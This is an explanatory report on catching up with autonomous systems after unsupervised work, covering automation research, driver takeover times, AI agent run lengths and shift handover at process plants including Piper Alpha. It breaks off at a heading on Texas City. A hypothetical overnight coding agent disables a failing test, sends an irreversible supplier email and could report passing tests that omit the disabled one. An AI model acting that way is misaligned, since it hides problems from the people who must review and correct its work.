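# Catching up with an autonomous system after it has worked unsupervised

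## Why it is hard to return to a system that has acted alone

Many automated systems work unsupervised for long stretches. Cars steer themselves along motorways, chemical plants hold their temperatures through the night, and AI agents write software while their users sleep. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or email. Eventually a person comes back to the system and has to find out what it did, notice what went wrong and take charge again.

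Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how people return to a system that has acted alone for more than forty years, first in process plants and cockpits and later in cars and drones. Studies of people reviewing the finished work of AI agents have only begun to appear. The interfaces that help a returning person have much in common across these fields. They record the actions, results, states and messages of a run (one stretch of work, from when the system receives its instructions to when it stops). They summarize that record and raise alerts about possible anomalies, meaning events or states that depart from what someone expected, required or permitted. They also help the person resume the work, and they set when control passes between the person and the system.

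### Out of the loop

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for a computer, the computer acts from moment to moment, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervisory control and monitoring as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result. A driver leaves it when the car starts steering itself, even if the driver keeps watching the road. Someone who has left the room while a system works is further outside the loop than someone who is watching it.

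Such a person lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose account of it became standard, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. An operator may perceive that a tank is four-fifths full and still filling, understand that the outlet valve must have stuck, and foresee an overflow in ten minutes. Someone who comes back and reads every number on the screen has the first level, but may not understand what the numbers mean together or foresee what comes next.

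Endsley and Esin Kiris examined the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from specialists' rules, and studied what people did after it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They considered several possible causes, including reduced vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback an operator gets. Their results pointed most strongly to the shift from active to passive processing of information. People who watch a machine make decisions know the situation less well than people who make the decisions themselves. How much control the person kept also mattered a great deal.

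This is a problem for interface designers, because it suggests that more data on a screen will not by itself restore the awareness a person would have built by making the decisions. However, the result comes from a single task, and it concerns people working with the automation, who had some chance to follow it, unlike someone who was away. Kaber and Endsley's remedy was an intermediate level of automation, which keeps the person involved in part of the work and so is of little use to someone who delegated the job in order to sleep.

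### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the difficulty, predates these experiments. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. In her main irony, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer could not think how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong with the process, so they require unusual actions and more than average skill from an operator who has not practised for months.

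Bainbridge argues that operators who only monitor an automated process can lose both their manual skill and their knowledge of how the plant behaves. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant fades because people retrieve well what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most successful systems, where people rarely need to intervene, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

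Her remaining point, the most relevant to coming back, is that an operator in control has a mental picture of the current state of the process. This picture consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, which raw readings do not supply. It takes time to build, so an operator who must act at once has little to go on. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

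Operators cannot avoid this problem by watching the system constantly. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person, then a person cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge at a higher level whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

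*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and on plant practice, and reports no experiment of its own. However, a 2012 review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that in three fields that depend heavily on technology, the ironies remained even though reliability and speed had improved. The argument probably applies only in part to AI agents. The loss of manual skill hardly matters, since nobody has to steady a code base by hand. But a programmer who no longer writes the code could plausibly lose working knowledge and lack a picture of the current state. Camouflage also has a close counterpart, because an agent that works around an obstacle can deliver a result in which the obstacle no longer shows.

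### Three people who come back

When a car alerts its driver to take over, the driver has only seconds to respond. Researchers have run many experiments to measure how much time drivers need. The driver must understand the current scene, including the lane, the speed, the other vehicles and whatever is ahead that the car could not handle. What the car did ten minutes ago hardly matters. Nearly all the necessary information is visible through the windscreen, and the difficulty is taking it in fast enough.

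A plant operator more often has minutes. Bainbridge considers a manual shutdown feasible if the process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and she concludes that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The operator must learn the state of the plant and what work is unfinished. Instruments may not show that a closed valve was shut by a fitter for a repair that is still going on, and missing information of this kind at shift changes has contributed to serious accidents.

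The user of an AI agent has minutes or hours to catch up, and often no deadline, but must learn the actions, decisions and results of a whole run. A driver can look at the road, whereas the state of an agent's work is scattered across files, databases and sent messages. The choices that shaped the work may not be visible in any of them, as researchers interviewed for Suh, Zhang and colleagues' *Atlas* (2026) complained. The extra time is also less of an advantage than it seems, because the consequences of not checking can take longer to appear. A driver who ignores a request to take over will find out very soon, but if a user accepts an agent's work unread, it may be weeks before the user or a customer discovers a problem.

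However much time they have, a returning person wants to know what the current state is, what changed, what is unusual or awaits a decision, and what they were trying to achieve. The answers are quite different in the three cases.

| Question | Driver | Plant operator | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the state now? | Position, speed, nearby traffic | Levels, temperatures, which equipment is running | Condition of the files, data and outside systems that the agent worked on |
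| What changed? | Little that matters beyond the last few seconds | Adjustments and faults during the absence | Everything the agent did after receiving its instructions |
| What is unusual or awaits a decision? | The hazard or limit behind the car's request | Active alarms, equipment under repair, half-finished jobs | Failed checks, steps outside the instructions, open choices |
| What was I trying to achieve? | The route and the next turn | The production plan | The purpose of the task and the limits the user had in mind |

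Users may need help with the last question, what they wanted. Someone who has slept or started six other agents since giving an instruction may remember it but forget the reasons for it. Those reasons determine what counts as a good result. They also help answer the second-to-last question, what was unusual, because something is unusual only in comparison with what a person expected or wanted.

### How long agents now work alone

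Published figures on this subject measure different things and are easy to confuse. Some measure the size of the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. METR warns that this measures a task's difficulty, not directly how long an agent acts on its own, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The same caution applies to the finding in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had delegated a task that would take a person more than eight hours.

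The best recent figures on the length of single runs come from an October 2026 study by Suh and colleagues. They interviewed twelve people who used coding agents daily or nearly so, and who reported runs from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Eleven of the twelve said their typical runs could last four hours or more. These figures are the interviewees' own estimates, and the researchers had sought out people who give agents complex work.

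Other runs start with nobody present. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts a coding agent five times a day to work on eight software projects. The agent sorts reported problems, repairs failing builds and writes features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran then reviews and merges the results. Commercial products have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* describes an agent app for professionals and small-business owners that Anthropic previewed in October. The app reportedly keeps working after the user closes it, sends a briefing each morning and asks permission before sending messages or making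 payments.

Agents inside AI companies already produce more than employees can realistically read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Both ratios add together the hours of agents working in parallel, so they don't show how long any one run lasted. Wilmers and colleagues also calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a human, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which reports on the same study. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature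 of work*, sees this as an example of an old lesson from safety research, that new automation changes the work people do, and creates some work without precedent, rather than simply reducing it.

Outside OpenAI, only a minority of users seem to leave agents working alone for long. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured Codex use in June. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, and employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day across parallel agents. Daily running time was much lower outside the company, where around two thirds of users never had two agents working at once during the week studied. Older data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, show that the median uninterrupted stretch of work by its coding agent was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches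 lasted over 45 minutes.

That study also indicates how readily people stop approving an agent's actions. New users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

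Both sets of measurements probably understate unattended work. Johnston and colleagues left out turns that run from a script, and Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, so neither count would include a scheduled job like Holloran's. None of these sources measures what share of all users leave an agent running overnight.

### An overnight run

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent at 18:00 to move a company's billing service to a new database, then goes home. By 08:00 the next morning, the agent has logged 1,200 actions, changed 37 files, switched off one failing test, emailed a supplier and left two decisions open.

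The agent has taken 1,200 actions in fourteen hours. At ten seconds per log entry, the developer would need three hours and twenty minutes to read them all, and most would probably be routine. Only one entry records the disabled test. That test may have checked a quirk of the old database and no longer be needed, or it may have been the only thing that would have caught wrong invoices. The developer couldn't tell which from a report that all active tests pass, even if the report were true, because it wouldn't cover the disabled test.

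The developer has to make the two open decisions before the job is finished, which requires remembering why the company wanted a new database. The email is more urgent. The developer can restore the 37 files and switch the test back on, but can't unsend the email, and the supplier may have started acting on it before the developer returns.

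## How a driver regains awareness, and how long it takes

Researchers have timed drivers retaking control from automated cars in well over a hundred experiments, so driving offers the best evidence of how long a person needs to take charge again. Most of this work concerns conditional automation, or Level 3 on SAE International's scale, in which the car drives itself within certain limits and the driver may read, watch a film or play a game. When the car reaches a limit, such as a blocked lane or missing road markings, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. The time budget is the time the driver has before the system stops being in control. In most experiments it runs until the car would hit an obstacle or pass an exit.

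### From the request to the first deliberate input

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into stages. The driver perceives a signal (such as a sound, light or vibration), works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The stages can overlap. For example, a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the reason for the signal.

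The first movements are quick. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took an average of 0.5 seconds to look away from what they were doing, 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and about 3 seconds to check a mirror, according to Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

Studies have measured takeover time to different endpoints. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, measure from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. They decided against using the moment the hands return to the wheel, partly because the time this takes hardly varies between situations and the movement is probably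 closer to a reflex. Their definition excludes the time a driver needs to drive steadily again, which *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats as a separate phase.

Drivers are physically ready to take over before they understand the traffic around them. *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) cites an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers quickly had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, even if they had been busy with another task. But the busy drivers were worse at processing the traffic situation and strayed further from the centre of the lane.

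*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard test that is hard for drivers to pass by reflex. Each driver goes through 12 simulated takeovers on a three-lane motorway. The car travels at 100 km/h while the driver does something else, and the takeover request comes 221 metres, or 8 seconds, before the point where there may be an obstacle. A barrier blocks the lane in eight scenarios, and the other four require no lane change. In four of the eight scenarios with a barrier, a faster car is also coming up from behind in the lane the driver needs, so the driver must brake, let it pass and then change lanes. A driver who swerves as soon as the barrier appears would have an excellent takeover time but might hit the faster car.

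### Building a picture of the traffic

Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding separately from reaction by giving participants no controls. They showed 34 people animated clips from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants recreated its last moment by placing cars on a top-down view of the road, and marked each car as slower than their own, faster or equally fast. Each scene had two versions with the same ending but different starting points, and each half of the group saw one version, so the researchers could compare how well people knew the same scene after watching it for different lengths of time.

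Participants knew which lanes the cars were in after watching a clip for about 3 seconds. They kept getting better at reproducing the number of cars until about 7 seconds, and the distances until about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. The longest clip was 20 seconds, so the experiment doesn't show when that improvement ends. In 23 of the 24 pairs of clips, the people who saw the longer version made smaller errors in judging speed.

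This is probably because people cannot judge a car's speed at a glance. They have to find the car first and then watch how its position changes. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. In the first few seconds, participants looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. Later, they looked mostly at the road and switched to the mirrors less often.

Placing the cars tests perception, the first of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Relative speed also matters for the third level, foresight, because a driver needs both distance and speed to judge whether a gap in the next lane will still be there in three seconds. But nobody asked the participants what the other cars meant for them or what would happen next, so 7 to 12 seconds is how long it takes to know where the other cars are.

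Lu, Coster and de Winter also asked participants whether they had had enough time. Those who felt short of time did not rebuild the scenes noticeably worse than those who felt they had plenty. If this holds outside the laboratory, how ready a driver feels is a poor measure of how well they understand the scene.

The participants were 20 to 31 years old and came from an engineering university. They had no phone or newspaper to put down, and they knew a test was coming. The cars in the clips never changed lane or speed. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the time real drivers need, and most of these conditions would tend to produce an underestimate.

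Their clips also contained no hazards. Lu, Happee and de Winter showed 32 people a mix of clips, some in which the car ahead braked to a standstill and some with no hazard. After each clip, participants chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. When they had only 1 second to watch, they tended to keep looking at the hazard. Only 10% were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of these clips, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. Participants also placed the surrounding cars less accurately when there was a hazard. The researchers compare this to "weapon focus", in which witnesses to a crime look at the weapon and miss other details. With 3 seconds or more, participants were about equally aware of the traffic with and without a hazard.

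Choosing what to do was harder than noticing that something was wrong. After watching for 3 to 9 seconds, participants made the right choice in about 95% of the harmless scenes but in only 75 to 80% of the dangerous ones. Longer clips helped little with the dangerous scenes, presumably because participants could tell which lane was blocked only near the end.

Some people also chose correctly but could not reproduce the facts that made their choice correct. In scenes where a car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free, participants correctly swerved right 90 times, but in 31% of those cases they did not place a car nearby on the left when they reconstructed the scene. They may have seen the car and forgotten it while answering, or they may have noticed only that the right lane was free, which was all they needed. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a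 driver doesn't need a complete picture for every good decision, and an incomplete reconstruction afterwards doesn't prove that they acted blindly.

### Hazards that have not yet appeared

A stationary car is easy to notice, but a latent hazard is harder because the driver can see only its precursors, such as a van that is parked just before a crossing and might hide a pedestrian about to step out. To anticipate the hazard, the driver has to understand the scene as well as perceive it.

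Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, used a simulator to test how long drivers need to regain awareness. One group drove manually throughout. The others spent more than a minute on a task inside the car, were told not to look at the road, and then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. The researchers used eye movements to determine whether drivers had anticipated the hazard. The manual group detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers who had 4 seconds. Citing this experiment, Lu, Coster and de Winter report that returning drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had never given up control.

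Vlakveld and colleagues (2018), cited by Lu, Happee and de Winter, found a similar result. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Drivers with 4 seconds to take over looked at 29% of the latent hazards, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%. No group drove manually, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of these hazards an attentive driver would have missed.

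The 8 seconds are much longer than the average takeover time in the literature, which is below 3 seconds. A typical driver could therefore be steering for 5 seconds or more before anticipating trouble as well as someone who had been driving all along. Researchers who measured only the first turn of the wheel would count the takeover as complete at the start of that period.

### When nothing is urgent

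Many takeovers involve no emergency. A car that can drive itself only on motorways must hand over control at every exit, and it can plan this in advance. Researchers had mostly studied urgent takeovers, so Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied ordinary ones. Twenty-six people in a simulator travelled at 70 mph with nothing in the way. They either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and resumed control when the system prompted them.

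University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Drivers who were reading a newspaper were slower on average and varied more. Eriksson warned against using the short lead times from studies of emergencies in non-emergency handovers. With 7 seconds, for instance, drivers under stress may swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable if it avoids a crash but creates unnecessary danger otherwise.

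The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but had no reason to hurry, so this figure doesn't show how long that driver needed. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation, and the extremes they found illustrate the difference. In one experiment, people braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, they took an average of 19.8 seconds, but the request had started a 60-second countdown.

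In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2021) studied what people do with such extra time. They tested 31 people online, using 12 lead times that put the takeover request 6 to 60 seconds before a motorway exit. Participants played a number puzzle on their phones until the request, then watched the road and pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over. The video then stopped, and they answered 12 questions covering Endsley's three levels, such as whether the car ahead was indicating, what its driver intended and what they themselves now needed to do in response.

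Participants answered 64% of the questions correctly when they had 6 seconds, and 84% when they had 16. Scores were generally higher with 16 to 60 seconds than with 6 to 14, and levelled off somewhere between 16 and 30. This is later than the 7 to 12 seconds that Lu, Coster and de Winter found, probably because these participants had to leave a game, interpret more kinds of information and decide when to act.

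More time to look mostly improved perception. The share of correct answers about what was visible rose from 60% at 6 seconds to 88% at 18 seconds, then stayed around 80%. Answers about meaning and about what to do next did not clearly improve, and at 60 seconds only 56% of the answers about meaning were correct.

The case for the longest lead times is also weaker than the recommendation of 16 to 60 seconds suggests. The unadjusted average at 60 seconds was 67%, no better than at 12 or 14 seconds. The advantage appears only when the researchers adjust for how early each person took over. People who pressed the space bar long before the exit tended to know less about the situation, perhaps because it was not yet clear what the other cars would do. The researchers also removed 35 trials, about one in ten, in which participants missed the exit, so the scores cover only people who took over in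 time.

### Slow drivers and the average

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. Because practice made drivers faster, experiments may underestimate how long takeovers take on the road. Participants often get several requests in an hour, whereas someone who owns an automated car may go months between them.

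Liang and colleagues give the overall mean from these data as 2.72 seconds, with averages for single conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For real cars, they calculate a much lower mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Simulator studies don't necessarily overstate the time, though. If the manufacturers' drivers were employees paid to watch the road, as is common in trials of automated cars, they were already more aware of the road than someone reading a newspaper.

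A designer cannot tell from an average how long the slow drivers take, because takeover times are skewed to the right, with most short and a few very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to illustrate this. If the median is m and the spread is σ, the mean is m × e^(σ²/2), and the time by which a given share of drivers has responded is m × e^(zσ), where z is 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%.

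As an illustration, if drivers' times were lognormally distributed with a median of 2.5 seconds and a σ of 0.6, the mean would be 3.0 seconds, but the slowest 5% of drivers would take more than 6.7 seconds and the slowest 1% more than 10.1. In the studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median, which would correspond to a σ of about 0.48 under the same assumption. With that σ, the slowest drivers would be closer to the average but still much slower.

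| | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Mean | 3.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 90% of drivers have responded by | 5.4 s | 4.6 s |
| 95% have responded by | 6.7 s | 5.5 s |
| 99% have responded by | 10.1 s | 7.6 s |

With the wider spread, 38% of drivers would not have effectively steered or braked before the car stopped driving itself, if it gave everyone the mean time to take over. Even with 7 seconds, a common choice in experiments, about 4% would not have responded. A fleet of cars could issue thousands of takeover requests a day, so 4% could mean many late responses.

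### Setting the time budget

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the budget separately for each takeover, using a simple rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre after the first input and allows for errors in the prediction. To estimate its size, the reviewers subtracted the takeover times measured in earlier studies from the budgets those studies had recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget would come after the driver's first input.

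Those 6 seconds are a rough guide at best, because the estimate partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies the review lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A team that compares 4 seconds with 7 and finds 7 better will recommend 7, even if 9 would have been better still.

The rule also requires a prediction for the individual driver. In the lognormal example with the wider spread, a car that predicted the mean of 3 seconds for everyone and added a 6-second buffer would allow 9 seconds. A driver at the 95th percentile would take over after 6.7 seconds, leaving 2.3, but in one experiment the reviewers describe, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. One or two drivers in a hundred would still not have made any input when the 9 seconds ran out.

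Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict reaction time from pupil size and eye movements in the 5 seconds before a takeover request. Their best model classified reaction times with an accuracy of 0.818. This is promising, but they had usable data from only 27 of 42 drivers and tested the model on about 22 trials. They measured reaction time as the time until drivers pressed a "takeover" button, which drivers may do before they actually steer or brake.

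Drivers also take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues summarize an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which studies with budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds had mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. A car therefore cannot simply predict a takeover time and add a buffer, because the longer budget changes the takeover time. Liang and colleagues recognize this dependence and suggest experiments to map it, but nobody has yet produced the curve of takeover time against budget that a car would need.

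The road and the sensors also limit how much warning a car can give. At 120 km/h it covers 233 metres in 7 seconds and 500 metres in 15, so it must detect a broken-down vehicle 500 metres away to give the driver 15 seconds' warning. Long warnings are easiest to give where drivers are in least danger, such as before an exit on a planned route, which the car can anticipate from a map alone.

A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, peaks and then slowly declines. Drivers may ignore a request as a false alarm if it comes long before any visible reason for it, and they may become complacent if the budget is always generous. One experiment in the review found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

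The evidence for this curve is stronger at short time budgets than at long ones. Several experiments have found collisions and abrupt manoeuvres when the budget was short. The decline at long budgets is a qualitative proposal that depends partly on counting comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and the reviewers expect safety to stay high there. People also differ in what feels too long. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The range of suitable times is clearly different for someone who has been asleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that raised the reclined seat, announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds and repeated a warning tone every 5 seconds.

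### Displays that explain the request

Besides giving drivers more time, a designer can help them use it better, most simply by choosing a signal that people notice. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which drivers watching a video took over after an average of 2.42 seconds when the request was only visual, and 1.88 seconds when the car added vibration. A vibrating seat prompts the driver to act but doesn't indicate what is wrong or which way to steer.

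Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, studied a display that projects graphics onto the driver's view of the road. Its messages follow a scheme based on Endsley's three levels: what is happening ("please take over"), why (a vehicle has broken down ahead) and how to respond (change lanes to the right). One version showed all three messages at once. The other showed the request first, added the reason after 1.5 seconds and the recommended action after 3 seconds. Twenty-one people watched videos with a time budget of 7 seconds while the researchers tracked their eyes.

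People first looked at the stepwise version after 0.60 seconds instead of 1.21, and they looked at the display about three times instead of six or seven. They rated it as more usable, at 78 points out of 100 compared with 70, and said they understood the car's intentions slightly better. They looked sooner and understood better only when the graphics were static; with pulsing icons and moving lines, the order of presentation made no significant difference to either.

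These results compare ways to arrange an explanation. They don't show whether an explanation helps, because every participant eventually saw the same content and no group saw a request without an explanation. The participants also only watched and never took over. Fewer looks at the display may mean that it was easier to read, or simply that there was less to read in the first 3 seconds, as the researchers acknowledge.

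The timing would also need to change before anyone used it in a car. The advice on which way to steer appeared 3 seconds after the request, but the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' data had already steered or braked by then. Many drivers would see the advice after they had begun to do something else.

According to Lu, Happee and de Winter, Yang and colleagues tested a strip of lights that informed drivers about the state of the automation and potential hazards. Drivers with the strip looked at the road more often while the car was driving itself. When they had to take over, they were more likely to steer and less likely to slam on the brakes as their first response. The lights were working before the takeover request, so these drivers may have done better because they were already more aware of the situation. However, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which some drivers kept looking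 at projected graphics during an emergency instead of at the hazard. A visual explanation can draw the driver's eyes away from the road, which matters more when there is less time to respond.

### What carries over to other systems

All these experiments test how well people understand the scene in front of them. Participants said where the cars were, how fast they were moving or what to do next, or the researchers recorded where they looked. The researchers did not ask what the automation had done while the driver was reading. People can take in the positions of six cars within 12 seconds, and looking for longer adds little, but the developer returning to the overnight run has no comparable scene to look at. The measured times are therefore no guide to how long someone needs to catch up on an AI agent's run.

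A closer parallel is an agent that calls someone back in the middle of a run. If it asks permission to delete some records and will go ahead after five minutes unless the user objects, the user has a time budget of five minutes to understand the current situation, much as a driver does before taking over. The driving research would suggest choosing the limit with slow responders in mind and checking whether users start ignoring requests that come too early or too often. This is an extrapolation, since none of the experiments involved such an agent. A designer can also make the agent wait for an answer, which is usually not possible for a car on a motorway.

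The order of events probably applies to people taking over from an agent better than the times do. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel in 1.5 seconds, but need 8 seconds or more to anticipate hidden hazards as well as someone who has been driving all along. The physical part of taking over from an agent is often a single click. Clicking "approve" requires even less engagement than gripping a steering wheel, so it is weaker evidence that the person has understood anything. Logging that click as human review is a mistake, like treating drivers as aware of the road once their hands reach the wheel.

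Drivers' slow improvement in judging speed also has a plausible counterpart for developers. A returning developer can see how many invoices are failing at 08:00, but not whether the number has been rising since midnight. A driver can see how traffic is changing by watching the road for another ten seconds, while the developer would have to wait much longer or look at values the system stored overnight.

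## Handover in process control

An operator starting a morning shift at a refinery also has to find out what happened overnight, but can ask a colleague who was there. At a shift change, one person hands responsibility and information to another at a time both know in advance. When the automation fails, the operator on duty has to take over from a machine, usually without warning. Accident investigators have documented shift changes in great detail, while much of the evidence on automation failures comes from experiments in simulated plants.

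### From one shift to the next

*Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides a handover into three steps. The outgoing operator prepares, which in practice means updating the log and noting unfinished jobs. The two operators then talk through the state of the unit. Finally, the incoming operator takes on responsibility while cross-checking the information, for instance by comparing the log with the instruments. The HSE wants the conversation to be face to face and two-way, supported by a written record. It also wants companies to work out beforehand what incoming staff need to know.

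Each step can catch a different mistake. A log keeps details that a tired operator would forget to mention after twelve hours. Discussing the log exposes entries the incoming operator has misunderstood, and inspecting the plant can reveal facts neither operator knew. *Effective Shift Handover* (Plocher, Yin and colleagues) cites research on aircraft maintenance in which face-to-face handovers with written support led to fewer errors than written handovers where all conversation went through a supervisor.

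The incoming operator should take an active part in the handover. *Shift-Handover*, a series of articles by the control-system maker Yokogawa, recommends that the outgoing operator describe each log entry and the incoming operator ask questions about it. The incoming operator then says what results to expect, which takes more understanding than repeating the entry, and the outgoing operator confirms or corrects the prediction.

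Logs differ mainly in how much they leave the operator to decide. A loosely structured log has broad headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment", and the operator chooses what to record under them. A structured log has specific subheadings for the equipment, work and conditions that the next shift needs to know about. If there is nothing to report under one of them, the operator has to write that down. A blank space could mean that everything is fine or that the operator forgot to fill it in, whereas "nothing to report" shows that the operator saw the subheading.

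Companies do not always follow this advice. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* summarizes an HSE study of 16 offshore companies, some of which gave staff no adequate training or written guidance on handover and hardly ever checked how it went. Some of the advice is also hard to follow. The HSE recommends finishing risky maintenance within one shift, but ABS, which sets standards for ships and offshore installations, notes that this is often impossible.

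### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea was relying on one pump to send condensate, a light flammable liquid, into its export pipeline. Workers had shut down the standby pump for maintenance. They had also removed its pressure safety valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high, and covered the open pipe ends with metal discs called blind flanges. The valve work was unfinished when the shift ended at 18:00, according to SPE's *Process Safety*.

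That night the running pump failed and would not restart. Marsh (2023), in *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak*, explains that rising liquid levels would eventually have shut down the whole platform. The night operators knew about the maintenance on the standby pump and began returning it to service, but they did not know that the valve had been removed. Plocher and colleagues recount that the crews had discussed the pump work at handover without mentioning the valve, and that nobody had recorded its removal in the control room or maintenance logs. When the operators started the pump, condensate leaked out and exploded, starting a disaster that killed 167 people. The public inquiry thought the condensate had most likely escaped through an unsecured flange where the valve had been, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

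Lord Cullen's inquiry named failures of communication and weaknesses in management control as the underlying causes, according to the government's summary of his report in Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The permit system, meant to track maintenance through written authorizations, had already broken down in an earlier accident, for which a court fined the platform's operator, Occidental. According to Human Factors 101, a website on safety and human behaviour, Cullen also found no written procedure for shift handover. The lead production operator decided what to write on a notepad and pass on, and the logs did not always cover maintenance.

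The night shift's information was true but incomplete, and the gap was hard to notice because someone who knows about one job on a pump has no particular reason to ask whether there is another. Looking at the pump would not have helped much either, because the valve belonged in the module above, out of sight, as Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* points out.

The HSE states that most accidents caused by poor communication at handover involved planned maintenance. *A Critical Shift* (Plocher, Laberge and Thompson, 2012) identifies work still in progress at the shift change as a common feature of such accidents.

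### Texas City

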